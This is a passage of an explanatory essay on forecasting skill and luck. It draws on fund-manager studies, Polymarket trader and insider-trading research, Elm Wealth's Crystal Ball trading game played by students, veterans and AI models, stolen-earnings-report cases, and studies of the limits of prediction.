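About half of the average also comes from diversification. Berk and van Binsbergen compared funds with Vanguard index funds after Vanguard's costs, so a fund gets credit for providing the diversification that Vanguard charges for. Market timing and the choice of investments account for the other half, which also persists.

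Fama and French reject most of the Berk–Green predictions. In their data, investors' combined net alpha was about −0.8% to −1.0% a year, whereas the theory predicts zero. They add that if funds as a group beat the market before costs, the gain must come at the expense of active investors outside the funds. Berk and van Binsbergen, by contrast, found a net alpha very close to zero. They included more kinds of funds and used a benchmark that people could have bought, so the disagreement is partly about what investors would otherwise have done with their money.

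Net alpha is the right measure for investors, because it shows whether they gained by choosing a fund. But it can't show whether the manager has skill, because a skilled manager's net alpha would be zero once the fund had grown to its natural size. Fee income shows what the fund company earned, but in the table the unskilled manager collects as much in fees, at the investors' expense, as the skilled one does. Value added separates those two managers if the record is long enough to rule out luck. But it measures the work of a whole company, including its research and trading, so it doesn't show how much of the money came from one person's better forecasts.

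## Who makes money on prediction markets

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can calculate what every account has gained or lost. They have far more records than researchers who study funds do. But the accounts are anonymous, and the records don't show why someone made a trade. A profit might come from forecasting, supplying offers to impatient traders, reacting quickly to news, or using inside information.

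### How the profits divide

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. According to Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading*, the data cover 2.4 million users from November 2022 to March 2026, and 69% of accounts lost money. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, gives figures of 84% and 70.8%, which come from an earlier draft.

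Profits on a single subject can be even more concentrated. The top 1% of accounts took 91% of Polymarket's profits on the 2026 US midterm elections, about $23 million, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

Profits can be this concentrated even if no one has any skill. Suppose 990 people bet $10 each and ten people bet $10,000 each, all at even odds on separate fair coin tosses. About 500 people win, including five of the big bettors. Those five are 1% of the winners and take 91% of the profits.

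Most people bet small amounts. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. The typical account made 46 trades, spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. While 58% of accounts gained or lost less than $100, 7% gained more than $1,000 and 9% lost more than $1,000. Pew found the accounts through recent trades on ten busy events, so its sample probably overrepresents active users and misses people who had already lost their money and quit.

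Heavy trading did not guarantee a profit. Of the users who made at least 1,000 trades in those six weeks, 27% gained more than $1,000 and 33% lost more than $1,000. The typical loss in this group was about $140.

### Testing accounts for skill

Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung (2026), in *Prediction Market Accuracy*, tried to separate skilled winners from lucky ones using every Polymarket trade from 2023 to 2025, totaling $13.76 billion across 1.72 million accounts and 210,322 markets. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their test. They keep the size, price and timing of an account's trades and randomize only the direction. For each event, a simulated coin toss decides whether the account keeps its real position or takes the opposite one at the same price, which turns a profit into an equal loss. They repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value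 is the share of simulations in which the account does at least as well as it really did.

Suppose an account made $50 on one event and $20 on another, and lost $10 on a third, for a total of $60. Randomizing the direction of its trades on each event gives eight equally likely totals, from −$80 to $80. Two of them are at least $60, so the p-value is 25%. All trades on an event switch direction together, so ten winning bets on one election don't count as ten separate successes.

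| Group | Result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | p-value below 0.05 | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | Profit, but not significant | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | Loss, but not significant | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | p-value above 0.95 | 6.4% |
| Market makers | Identified separately by how they trade | 0.1% |

Skilled winners and market makers together made a little over 30% of all gains, and lucky winners made the other 69%. Only 12% of the top earners were in the skilled group, according to Stephanie's *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds*. About 60% of the lucky winners lost money on another sample of events, only slightly better than the 68% of all accounts that lost money overall. Profits are therefore a poor guide to later results for traders who fail the skill test. Some of these traders may still be good forecasters, because someone who makes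 a few large bets has little chance of passing.

The 3.14% figure is not by itself evidence of skill, because up to 5% of accounts would pass by luck if every account's directions were random. The actual share of lucky passes should be lower, since an account with fewer than five events can't reach a p-value below 0.05. The researchers' main analysis used accounts that had traded in at least ten events.

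A repeat test provides better evidence. Of the accounts that passed on one set of events, 44% passed again on a separate set, when luck alone would give about 5%. Nechepurenko contrasts this with about 10% in published studies of mutual-fund managers. But the researchers split the events at random, not by date, so their result shows that accounts did well across different events, whereas fund studies usually test whether success in one period continues into the next.

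Another weakness of the test, as Nechepurenko describes it, is that it compares each account with one that is equally likely to be on either side, not with one that pays fair prices. Someone who buys contracts at 95 cents when the true chance is 95% has no edge, but has a 60% chance of winning ten in a row. With equal stakes, only one simulation in 1,024 would do as well, so this person would count as skilled. They would also have a 60% chance of passing again on ten new events. Regularly buying fairly priced favorites could therefore look like lasting skill, and regularly buying fairly priced long shots like a lasting lack of it.

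Gomez-Cram and colleagues also found that skilled accounts' orders predicted the next price changes. Orders for fairly priced favorites wouldn't do that, so this is better evidence that the accounts had information, provided the researchers measured it on events they had not used to select the accounts. In a newspaper column, *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram credits about 3% of accounts with most of the price's movement toward the right answer and says they react to news the moment it arrives. This resembles the marginal-trader hypothesis from the Iowa market.

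Passing the test doesn't show what an account's owner is good at. Sports and politics each make up about 35% of the trading volume in the data, and cryptocurrency another 19%. As Nechepurenko points out, the skilled group could include people who follow injury news, people who compare prices across exchanges, and people with government secrets. Some may be good at reading contract rules. One example where this mattered is a $269 million contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30, 2026. After a US rescue operation there, the contract's price fell close to zero because traders thought the operation didn't count, but it then settled as Yes. People who had bought No lost money because of a ruling on the operation rather than their forecast of military events.

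*Whether Is Not When* (2026) tests skill on a narrower set of Polymarket contracts, those on whether the same event will happen by each of several dates. Because the dates vary, the paper can split each account's profit into a part from judging whether the event would happen and a part from judging when. Of 13,241 accounts with timing profits or losses on at least five such events, 7.8% had a statistically significant timing profit, compared with the 5% expected from luck. The paper estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% had skill in timing and that almost none had skill in judging whether events would happen.

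Here the researchers did divide the record by date. Of the accounts that passed on the earlier half, 22.5% also passed on the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. That is fairly good evidence of lasting skill in a small group. But the same accounts' trades added nothing to the accuracy of current prices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that skilled accounts generally make prices accurate. They may earn their money from the way they trade. Accounts with significant profits on at least ten events posted the offer, rather than accepting someone else's, in 62% of their volume, compared with 36% for others.

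Akey and colleagues found only modest persistence in traders' results from month to month, and warn that this persistence may reflect which accounts are in the sample. People who lose money often quit, so traders with results in two successive months aren't typical.

### Picking the outcome and getting a good price

In *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Della Vedova (2026) argues that profits don't come from forecasting. The study splits the return on 222 million Polymarket trades into direction (whether the trader picked the right side) and execution (how good a price they got). Quantpedia summarizes the results under the same title. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Among human traders, the returns from direction and execution were almost unrelated.

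Win rates alone are a poor measure of forecasting because they ignore the price. Someone who buys at 85 cents and wins 80% of the time loses an average of 5 cents per contract, while someone who buys at 50 cents and wins 55% of the time gains an average of 5 cents. The second trader wins less often but showed better judgment, by buying contracts that were more likely to pay out than their price implied.

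Much of what Della Vedova counts as execution could be forecasting. About 70% of the automated traders' advantage came from when they bought. On average, they entered more than eight days before the outcome, while casual traders entered about three days before. Someone who buys at 50 cents because they expect the evidence to push the price to 85 has made a good forecast. But the automated traders might also have made money simply by posting patient offers early on, when few others were doing so, and their timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

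Della Vedova's stronger evidence against forecasting is that no type of trader picked winners more often than prices implied, but this is an average over large groups. *Prediction Versus Execution*, by LeCompte, reports that Della Vedova's study counts an account as a bot if it made more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total. By that definition there are 73,935 bots, some of which may be people who trade often. Nearly all of Pew's heavy traders would also count as bots, and most of them seem to have lost money. Bots as a group could make a large profit even if most of them lost money, and a few could have real forecasting skill.

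### Supplying offers and reacting quickly

Traders call someone who posts a standing offer a maker, and someone who accepts one a taker. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents based on public information, and a maker offers to buy at 48 and sell at 52. The maker earns an average of 2 cents from each taker who has no private information, but loses 18 cents to a taker who knows the contract is worth 70 and buys at 52. The maker breaks even if one taker in ten is that well informed, so posting offers is profitable only if most takers know little or the maker withdraws offers before informed traders accept them.

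On Polymarket, Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly post offers (as "makers") and unsuccessful ones mostly accept them (as "takers"). The study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts that documented the favorite–longshot bias also found that makers earned higher returns than takers, although both did badly on long shots. In its explanation, traders' beliefs determine which role they take. Someone who thinks a 5-cent contract is worth 10 cents will accept the current offer, while someone who thinks it is worth 5 will wait for a better price. If people slightly overestimate small chances, those who overestimate them most become takers and overpay.

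These results are evidence that patient traders earn more, but makers may also forecast better than takers. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined 738,393 trades on Polymarket's contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. Takers paid a 1.8% fee, and makers received no rebate for posting offers. The paper concludes that makers profited by holding positions that turned out right, rather than from the gap between buying and selling prices. That suggests some skill in choosing sides. However, the evidence covers only about 24 hours and one cryptocurrency. Makers can also profit at resolution without such skill, since one who sells a contract worth 50 cents for 52 and keeps the position earns 2 cents, on average, when the contract resolves.

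Makers and takers can both profit from speed. When news breaks, a fast taker can accept outdated offers, and a fast maker can withdraw them. When Bitcoin contracts were about to end and the outcome was still close, makers offered much less. But reacting within seconds can't explain why bots bought, on average, more than a week before the outcome.

Speed matters especially to people who copy successful accounts. If a skilled trader pays 30 cents for a contract worth 36 and the price rises to 37 before a follower buys, the trader expects to gain 6 cents and the follower to lose 1. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) lists trading costs, thin order books and delays like this one as reasons that copying an account's bets may not reproduce its returns.

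### Suspected insiders and the Maduro contract

Someone who knows about a military raid in advance can profit from it without good judgment under uncertainty. The skill test can't detect a person who bets once, so Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule to look for insiders. The rule flags accounts that opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event, stopped afterward, and made at least $1,000 in profit on at least $1,000 of trades.

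The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with an average profit of about $15,000 and a median of about $2,800. So together they made about $29 million, equal to 0.2% of the trading volume in the data. Nechepurenko notes that some of these accounts could belong to newcomers attracted by a famous event, people collecting promotional rewards, or traders who open new accounts for privacy. The rule also misses insiders who use an old account.

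The flagged accounts' purchases strongly predicted outcomes, but this is weak evidence of inside information because only accounts that made money could be flagged. Mitts and Ofir (2026) used a broader screen and estimated $143 million in anomalous profits between 2023 and early 2026. Their screen also selects partly on profitability, so some of those profits probably came from luck.

Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that long-shot bets in military markets won 52% of the time, far more often than the prices of long shots would imply. But many of these bets may depend on the same few operations, so one surprise attack could make many of them win together. The group's later report, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), sorted 12,355 accounts that bet on long shots and labeled 556 of them potential insiders. It identified 152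 suspicious accounts in military markets.

The best-documented case concerns Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, whom US forces seized in Caracas on January 3, 2026. Polymarket had a contract on whether he would be out of office by January 31. Gomez-Cram and colleagues examined three new accounts that bet on it shortly before the raid and made a combined $626,484. The most profitable account was opened on December 27 and made $409,882 on $33,933 of trading.

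On April 23, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant who had allegedly helped plan the operation. They accused him of using classified information to make about $409,881 from 13 trades on Maduro and Venezuela contracts. That figure matches the largest account's profit almost to the dollar, but Nechepurenko does not say that the account was his. The indictment was the first US federal one for insider trading on a prediction market, and as of May the charges remained allegations. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of these contracts, announced its own case the same day, in a release that the law firm Katten cites.

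The skill test classified all three accounts as lucky winners. One of them later made a $4,000 trade on something else, so the insider rule, read strictly, would not flag that account. Anyone who knows the rule could avoid being flagged in the same way.

Akey and colleagues studied the most successful accounts in detail and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits. That conclusion fits the amounts involved, since even the $143 million estimate is spread over many accounts, and the biggest winners generally trade many times. Inside information can still dominate a particular contract, especially one on a secret decision that a few people control.

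Macey and Enriques (2026) consider the information in prices to be the main social product of prediction markets, so insider trading could have social value if it makes prices more informative. Per dollar traded, the flagged accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as the skilled accounts did. But Gomez-Cram and colleagues found no significant reduction in pricing errors from the flagged accounts' trading, perhaps because it was concentrated in so few events.

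### When one person has several accounts

All these studies count accounts, and Pew warns that one person may run several. Splitting bets across accounts can make a skilled person look lucky. Suppose someone wins 28 of 40 equal bets at even odds. The chance of doing at least that well by luck is under 1%. If they divide the bets among four accounts and win seven of ten on each, the chance for each account is about 17%, so the test would classify the accounts as four lucky winners and no skilled ones. With a longer record, the same person could appear as four skilled winners.

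Account results can also mislead when one person has several accounts. A person who buys Yes in one account and No in another at fair prices ends up with one winning account and one losing account, but no net gain. Someone could also publicize only the best of several accounts, much as a fund company can close funds that perform badly. People who open many accounts to collect promotions may raise the share of accounts that lose money without increasing the number of people who do.

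The effect of multiple accounts on these figures depends on who uses them. If the biggest winners each use several accounts, profits are concentrated in a smaller share of people than the 76.5% figure suggests. If small losing bettors have many accounts, the share of people who lose is lower than 69%. Totals such as the bots' $133 million don't depend on how many people own the accounts, so they are more reliable than counts of skilled traders, provided the researchers classified the accounts correctly.

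## Trading with tomorrow's news in hand

Someone who knew in advance that US forces would seize Nicolás Maduro could be almost certain how the Polymarket contract on his departure would settle. People who buy shares and bonds can't be as certain, even if they know the news in advance, because they still have to guess how others will react to it. Nassim Taleb, a writer and former trader, conjectured that an investor who got the news 24 hours early would go bust in less than a year.

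### The Crystal Ball Challenge

Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes an experiment the investment firm ran in November 2023. The firm gave $50 each to 118 young adults, most of them graduate students in finance or business. They traded the S&P 500 index and 30-year US Treasury bonds on 15 past days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022. Before each trade, they saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page, with market prices blacked out. For example, a player who saw Wednesday's page, which reported Tuesday's events, bought or sold at Monday's closing prices and got out at Tuesday's.

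Players could skip any trade. They could also use leverage to take a position worth up to 50 times their own money in each market. At ten times leverage, a 1% price change adds or removes 10% of a player's money.

The average player finished with $51.62, a gain of 3.2%. About 45% lost money, 16% went bust, and 20% reached the maximum payout of $100. The table compares these results with two others from the same days and with a recalculation of the players' own trades.

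| | Stocks, correct | Bonds, correct | Each $1 became, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 players | 48.2% | 56.2% | $1.03 |
| The same trades with steady leverage | 48.2% | 56.2% | $1.10 |
| Five veteran traders | 56% | 71% | $2.30 |
| A simple news rule | 58% | 64% | $2.40 |

The players predicted the direction correctly on 51.5% of 2,067 trades. They were right on less than half of their stock trades, mostly because they tended to bet on rises. They bet on a rise in 62.5% of their stock trades and 59.6% of their bond trades, but stocks rose on only six of the 15 days and bonds on nine, according to price moves that Elm Wealth published later. Someone who bet on rises equally often without seeing the front page would have been right about 47.5% of the time on stocks and 52% on bonds. So the news added almost nothing to the players' accuracy on stocks and about four percentage points to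 their accuracy on bonds. Their success with bonds came on days with an employment report or a Federal Reserve announcement, when they were right 58% of the time, compared with half the time on other days.

The players also bet too much. Their average leverage was 13 times for stocks and 10 times for bonds, and their combined leverage exceeded 20 on about 30% of the days they traded. On one of the 15 days the S&P 500 fell 3.5%, enough to wipe out anyone who had bought it with 29 times leverage. Players also didn't bet more when they were more likely to be right, since average leverage on a given day had almost no correlation with the share of players who got that day right.

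Elm Wealth recalculated the results with constant leverage of six times for stocks and eight times for bonds, roughly the Kelly amounts for someone who expects to be right 55% of the time. No players would have gone bust, and the share losing more than half their money would have fallen from 28% to 4%. But the average gain would have risen only to 10%, because better sizing can't produce much profit from forecasts that are right 51.5% of the time.

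The simple news rule did better on both counts. It sold bonds when most of the front-page news pointed to a stronger economy, higher inflation, higher energy prices, a stronger euro or tighter Fed policy, and bought them when the news pointed the other way. A similar rule covered stocks. The researchers wrote the rule knowing what had happened, although Elm Wealth presents it as something players could have done. There were at most 15 stock trades, so a success rate of 58% must mean seven out of 12, one more than coin flips would average.

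### How much the experiment can show

The five veterans, who included the founder of a large hedge fund and the head of trading at a large US bank, all made money. They were right on 63% of their trades, skipped about a third of the opportunities and varied the size of their bets widely. Elm Wealth attributes their results mainly to how well they sized their bets. This skill is hard to separate from how well they read the news, because knowing when to bet big requires knowing which news one understands.

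The comparison with the students is also uneven. Elm Wealth picked the veterans for their success, and the veterans played unsupervised. Anyone who traded through those years might have remembered how markets reacted to a famous headline. One veteran finished with 5.6 times the starting stake and the other four averaged about 1.5 times, whereas a student's payout was capped at double the stake.

That cap and the small, free stake may also explain some of the students' recklessness. A student who thought the front page was useless would lose nothing on average by gambling $50 on an even chance of $100. Elm Wealth also forgave any debts, and counting negative balances reduces the average gain from 3.2% to zero. So the 16% bust rate is weak evidence of how the students would manage their own savings.

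The accuracy figures also rest on only 15 days, which all 118 players faced, so the 2,067 trades amount to far fewer independent tests. A different 15 days could have given a noticeably different result. The days came from the more volatile half of the period, when news presumably mattered more than usual. Blacking out prices also didn't remove every clue, since journalists may call an employment report "weak" partly because bond prices rose after it. Both features should have made the game easier than trading on an ordinary day's bare facts. Elm Wealth sells investment advice, and its researchers have written a book on how much to invest, so the firm has an interest in the conclusion that sizing is what matters.

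### AI models on the same days

Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) reports how AI models did at the game. The price moves it lists imply the same maximum gain as in the original game, about 70,575-fold, so the test evidently used the same 15 days. Each model played ten times with an imaginary $1 million, which it was supposed to treat as the entire financial wealth of a typical middle-aged, wealthy investor. The standard version of Claude was right on 60.7% of trades and ChatGPT on 54.3%. Grok (48.8%) and Gemini (42.3%) did worse than chance.

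Versions that reasoned for longer interpreted the news better. Elm Wealth then told these versions to "read" its book on bet sizing and play again, which comes close to testing bet sizing separately from interpreting the news.

| Model | Book | Correct | Average stock leverage | $1 million became, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Before | 67.9% | 5.2 | $3.34 million |
| | After | 65.3% | 1.7 | $1.37 million |
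| GPT-5 | Before | 62.6% | 6.1 | $2.76 million |
| | After | 61.5% | 1.1 | $1.20 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Before | 55.3% | 14.6 | $0.53 million |
| | After | 57.9% | 3.3 | $1.30 million |

After Gemini read the book, its accuracy hardly changed, but its result went from a 47% loss to a 30% gain. Before, it had earned an average of 8.3% a day with a standard deviation of 53.3%. Wealth grows at roughly the average return minus half the variance, which here is 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or about −6% a day. Claude and GPT-5 made less profit after reading the book because they bet less. Elm Wealth thinks they had been taking far too much risk for the investor they were supposed to represent, and may have been a little too cautious afterward.

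On these figures, the best models read the news about as well as the veterans did. Ten rounds are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because a model tends to play the same 15 days in much the same way every time. The models might also have recognized the events and recalled what prices did. Elm Wealth monitored the reasoning of every model except Grok for signs of this. It is also some reassurance that on two of the days, all four standard models on average bought stocks and sold bonds, then lost on both.

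### News and surprise

Prices already reflect what people expect, so reading the news correctly is not enough to predict how they will move. The models may well have read those two front pages correctly, since buying stocks and selling bonds is the natural response to good economic news. Suppose economists expect an employment report to show 200,000 new jobs and it shows 150,000. Employment has grown, but by less than expected, so the surprise is negative. A front page that reports the 150,000 without the forecast can mislead a careful reader. Several players told Elm Wealth that the game would have been easier if they had known what the market was worried about at the time.

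Even a trader who knows the surprise has to guess which of its implications other traders will care about. Weak hiring suggests lower company profits, which hurts stocks, but it also makes an interest rate cut more likely, which helps them. Slower growth and lower interest rates both tend to raise government bond prices. This may be why the students and the veterans did better with bonds than with stocks. But fifteen days are too few to be sure, and the standard version of Claude did better with stocks, with average positions on the right side of 11 stock moves and only eight bond moves.

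A prediction-market contract on the unemployment rate avoids both problems because it pays according to the published number, regardless of how traders interpret it. Tomorrow's newspaper would be worth far more to someone trading on Kalshi than to someone trading the S&P 500, at least until other traders noticed and moved the price.

### Trading on stolen earnings reports

Company earnings are a better test of advance news than front pages, because researchers can measure the surprise by comparing results with analysts' published forecasts. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into the computers of three companies that distribute press releases and sold unpublished earnings reports to traders, who had a few hours to trade on them. The SEC (2015), the US securities regulator, charged 32 defendants and put the illegal profits at more than $100 million.

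*The signal quality of earnings announcements* (Xie, 2020) examines which reports the traders chose. *Knowing the Future Isn't That Helpful* (Levine, 2019), a newsletter that quotes an earlier version of the research at length, gives the details. The traders bet on 1,029 announcements and passed over about 10,100 others they could have read. If they could have foreseen prices, they would have concentrated on the tenth of shares that rose most and the tenth that fell most. Only 31% of their trades were in those two groups, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The shares they picked moved by an average of 5.15%, while those in the two extreme groups moved by 11.3%.

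The traders seem to have known which reports were hard to interpret. They were 40% more likely to trade when earnings and revenue both surprised in the same direction, and less likely to trade when analysts had disagreed beforehand. This helps explain how they got rich. Levine reports that the SEC alleged that some of them had a 77% success rate. However, the known trades come largely from court records, and investigators may have found some kinds of trade easier to prove than others.

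Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2026), in *Price Revelation from Insider Trades*, measured how closely prices follow earnings news in general, using about 44,000 announcements from the same years. The gap between a company's earnings and analysts' forecasts explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in overnight share returns. Adding a measure of the press release's tone, available for about 37,000 of the announcements, raised this to about 12%. If surprises and returns were normally distributed, a trader with both measures could predict the direction of the return about 61% of the time, close to the veterans' record in the Crystal Ball game. With accuracy this limited, the hackers' customers did well to ignore most of the news they had.

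Their trading also reduced their advantage, because it moved prices before the news came out. Overnight prices responded about 15% less to a surprise when hackers had access to the release. For the announcements in the SEC's cases, Akey and colleagues put the reduction as high as 50%. Martineau says in *Newswire hacker case reveals how traders with private information make choices* (2022) that traders who don't have both the numbers and the text risk not knowing how the price will respond.

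A second group, led by the Russian businessman Vladislav Klyushin, stole earnings reports from two companies that prepare firms' regulatory filings. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum of the United States* (2023), the group made $93 million between 2018 and 2020 and won on 68% of its trades in the shares of one victim's clients. It bought shares when the unpublished results were good and bet on a fall when they were bad. Even so, it lost $3.4 million on a $17.3 million trade around CrowdStrike's earnings in September 2019. After both victims locked the hackers out, the group nearly stopped trading on earnings and lost money on most of the few trades it made. This is good evidence that the profits came from the stolen reports rather than general trading skill.

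The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* (2024) adds that when earnings were far from analysts' forecasts, Klyushin had bet in the direction of the surprise about 85% of the time. The 68% and the 85% come from different sets of trades, so the gap between them is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the direction of a surprise is much easier to get right than the direction of the price. Being right about two thirds of the time still made Klyushin nearly $21 million on a $2.1 million investment, because he could repeat the bet hundreds of times.

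### Price moves that news does not explain

Prices still respond to news. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024) found that earnings announcements almost always make the announcing company's share price jump. But the size and direction of the jump are hard to predict, and many price changes happen without any announcement.

In 1988, the economist Richard Roll showed that much of the variation in share returns remains unexplained even with hindsight. He tried to explain the returns of large US companies using broad economic influences, the returns of other companies in the same industry, and public news about each company. On average, he could explain about 35% of the variation in monthly returns and 20% in daily returns. Leaving out the days around press reports about a company barely improved the fit, so company news could not be the main reason so much was unexplained. Roll's method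 also had an advantage over a newspaper from the future, because it used the movements of other share prices over the same period. He suggested that the rest of the variation came either from people trading on private information or from bursts of trading unrelated to any real information.

David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers reached a similar result for the whole US stock market in 1989. News about the economy, such as unexpected changes in production, inflation and interest rates, explained no more than about a third of the variation in returns. They then roughly reversed the Crystal Ball game, taking the 50 largest one-day moves in the S&P index since 1946 and looking up how *The New York Times* had explained each one the next day. Many of these moves had no important news behind them. For the crash of October 19, 1987, when the index fell by about 20%, the explanations were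 familiar worries about the dollar and the trade deficit.

Both studies may understate the role of news, because they could measure only some of it and had only rough measures of what people had expected. In Akey and colleagues' earnings data, adding the text of the press release nearly doubled the share of price movement that news could explain, so some of the movement that older studies counted as unexplained probably reflected news they couldn't measure.

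## Estimating how much can be predicted at all

Someone with better information might have predicted some of the share-price movement that Roll couldn't explain, but perhaps not all of it. Similarly, some of a forecaster's errors may be unavoidable. One way to estimate how much of the error is unavoidable is to work out how badly a perfect forecaster would do.

### The best possible Brier score

Suppose a forecaster knows that an event has a true chance p and says so. Their Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so on average it is

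p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Someone who says r instead has an average squared error of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only (r − p)² depends on the forecaster. Nobody can reduce p(1 − p), which depends on the questions, without learning something that changes p.

The table shows this floor for four sets of questions. The third column gives the score of a forecaster who always predicts the overall frequency of events in the set. The last column, R², is the fraction by which that score would fall if the forecaster knew the true probability of every event.

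| True chances | Best possible score | Always giving the average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| All 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

A forecaster who scores 0.17 on the second set is nearly perfect, while one who scores 0.12 on the third set typically misses the true chance by about 17 percentage points, despite the better score. A poor score alone therefore doesn't show poor judgment. The superforecasters' team polls scored 0.078 in the fourth season of the Good Judgment Project, but we can't tell from that score how much better they could have done.

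Nobody sees the true chances, and averaging r(1 − r) over a calibrated forecaster's own probabilities is not a reliable way to estimate the floor. That average always equals the forecaster's expected score, so every calibrated forecaster would seem to have reached the floor. In Foster and Hart's example of a place where it rains every other day, always forecasting 50% gives an estimate of 0.25, although someone who had noticed the pattern would score 0.

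### Skill and luck as shares of variance

The same reasoning applies to outcomes that are amounts, such as sales. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, divide success into skill and luck. Skill here means any stable quality of a person or product, and luck is whatever still varies among things of the same quality. If F is luck's share of the total variance, the best achievable R² is

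R² = 1 − F.

Suppose half of all songs are good and half are bad. Good songs sell either 10,000 or 30,000 copies, and bad songs sell either none or 20,000, with equal chances in each case. Good songs sell 10,000 more on average. With sales counted in thousands, the variance is 100 among songs of the same quality and 125 among all songs, so F is 0.8. A forecaster who judges every song's quality perfectly therefore has an R² of only 0.2.

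Martin and colleagues looked for such a ceiling on Twitter. They tried to predict how many retweets each of 852 million tweets containing links, posted in February 2015, would receive, using only information available before the tweet went out. Many earlier studies had watched the first retweets and predicted the rest. That is easier, because early popularity is a good guide to the total, but it reveals less about what makes something succeed in the first place.

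The researchers fitted their models to the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the final week. Models that used only a tweet's content, including how well its links had done before, had an R² below 0.05. Models with basic facts about the person tweeting, such as their number of followers, reached almost 0.2. Adding that person's past success raised the figure to 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete data. The best earlier result was about 0.34.

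So more than half of the variance remained unexplained. Martin and colleagues suspect that much of it is luck, because past success alone predicted almost as well as all the other information combined. That is a reason to doubt that more data of the same kind would help, but it is weaker evidence about different data, such as who was online at the time and what else they were reading. They also take the earlier model's good calibration as a sign that some of its errors were unavoidable, but calibration can't show that, as the rain example shows.

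To measure luck directly, they needed to start the same tweet from the same account many times, which is possible only in a simulation. They built an artificial network of 7 million accounts and gave each simulated tweet a reproduction number, the average number of further accounts each account passes it on to. They then simulated the tweet's spread 1,000 times for each of 8 million combinations of starting account and reproduction number.

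When all products were equally infectious, at a level that matched the average cascade on Twitter, a forecaster with perfect knowledge had an R² of 0.93, because some accounts have far more followers than others. When the reproduction number averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% between products, the forecaster's R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew each product's exact number. This is probably because more infectious products cause larger and more erratic cascades, which add more unpredictable variance than predictable variance.

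Martin and colleagues next gave the forecaster noisy estimates of the reproduction number. With a true value of 0.3, raising the typical error from 20% to 30% of that value cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. These figures show how much accuracy a forecaster loses by trusting a slightly wrong estimate. They aren't quite a limit on prediction, because every product in those runs was equally infectious, and a forecaster who knew this could have ignored the estimates.

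### Running the same market eight times

Researchers can also repeat history with real people on a small scale. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different groups. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

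The researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without download counts, where people chose independently. In the eight worlds, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Popular songs were more popular than in the independent group, and which songs became popular differed from world to world. Any two groups of people would differ somewhat, so the researchers also split the independent group at random many times and compared the halves. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did.

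When a second experiment listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, both inequality and unpredictability increased. The more participants saw of other people's choices, the more they seemed to agree about which songs were good. Someone who had seen only one world would therefore have thought, in hindsight, that the winner was an obvious favorite.

The experiment measures the limit on prediction for a forecaster who knows the songs and the general audience, which is about as much as a record company could hope to know. This is narrower than the conclusion Salganik and colleagues draw, that such markets have limits on predictability "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". The groups were alike on average, but each world had different individuals arriving in a different order. Someone who knew every visitor's taste and the order of arrival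 might have predicted much more.

### Predicting people's lives

A much larger test of prediction used data on real families from the Fragile Families study, which has followed children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), 160 teams of researchers received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

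The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple four-variable model did almost as well, using the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Errors depended much more on the family than on the team making the prediction.

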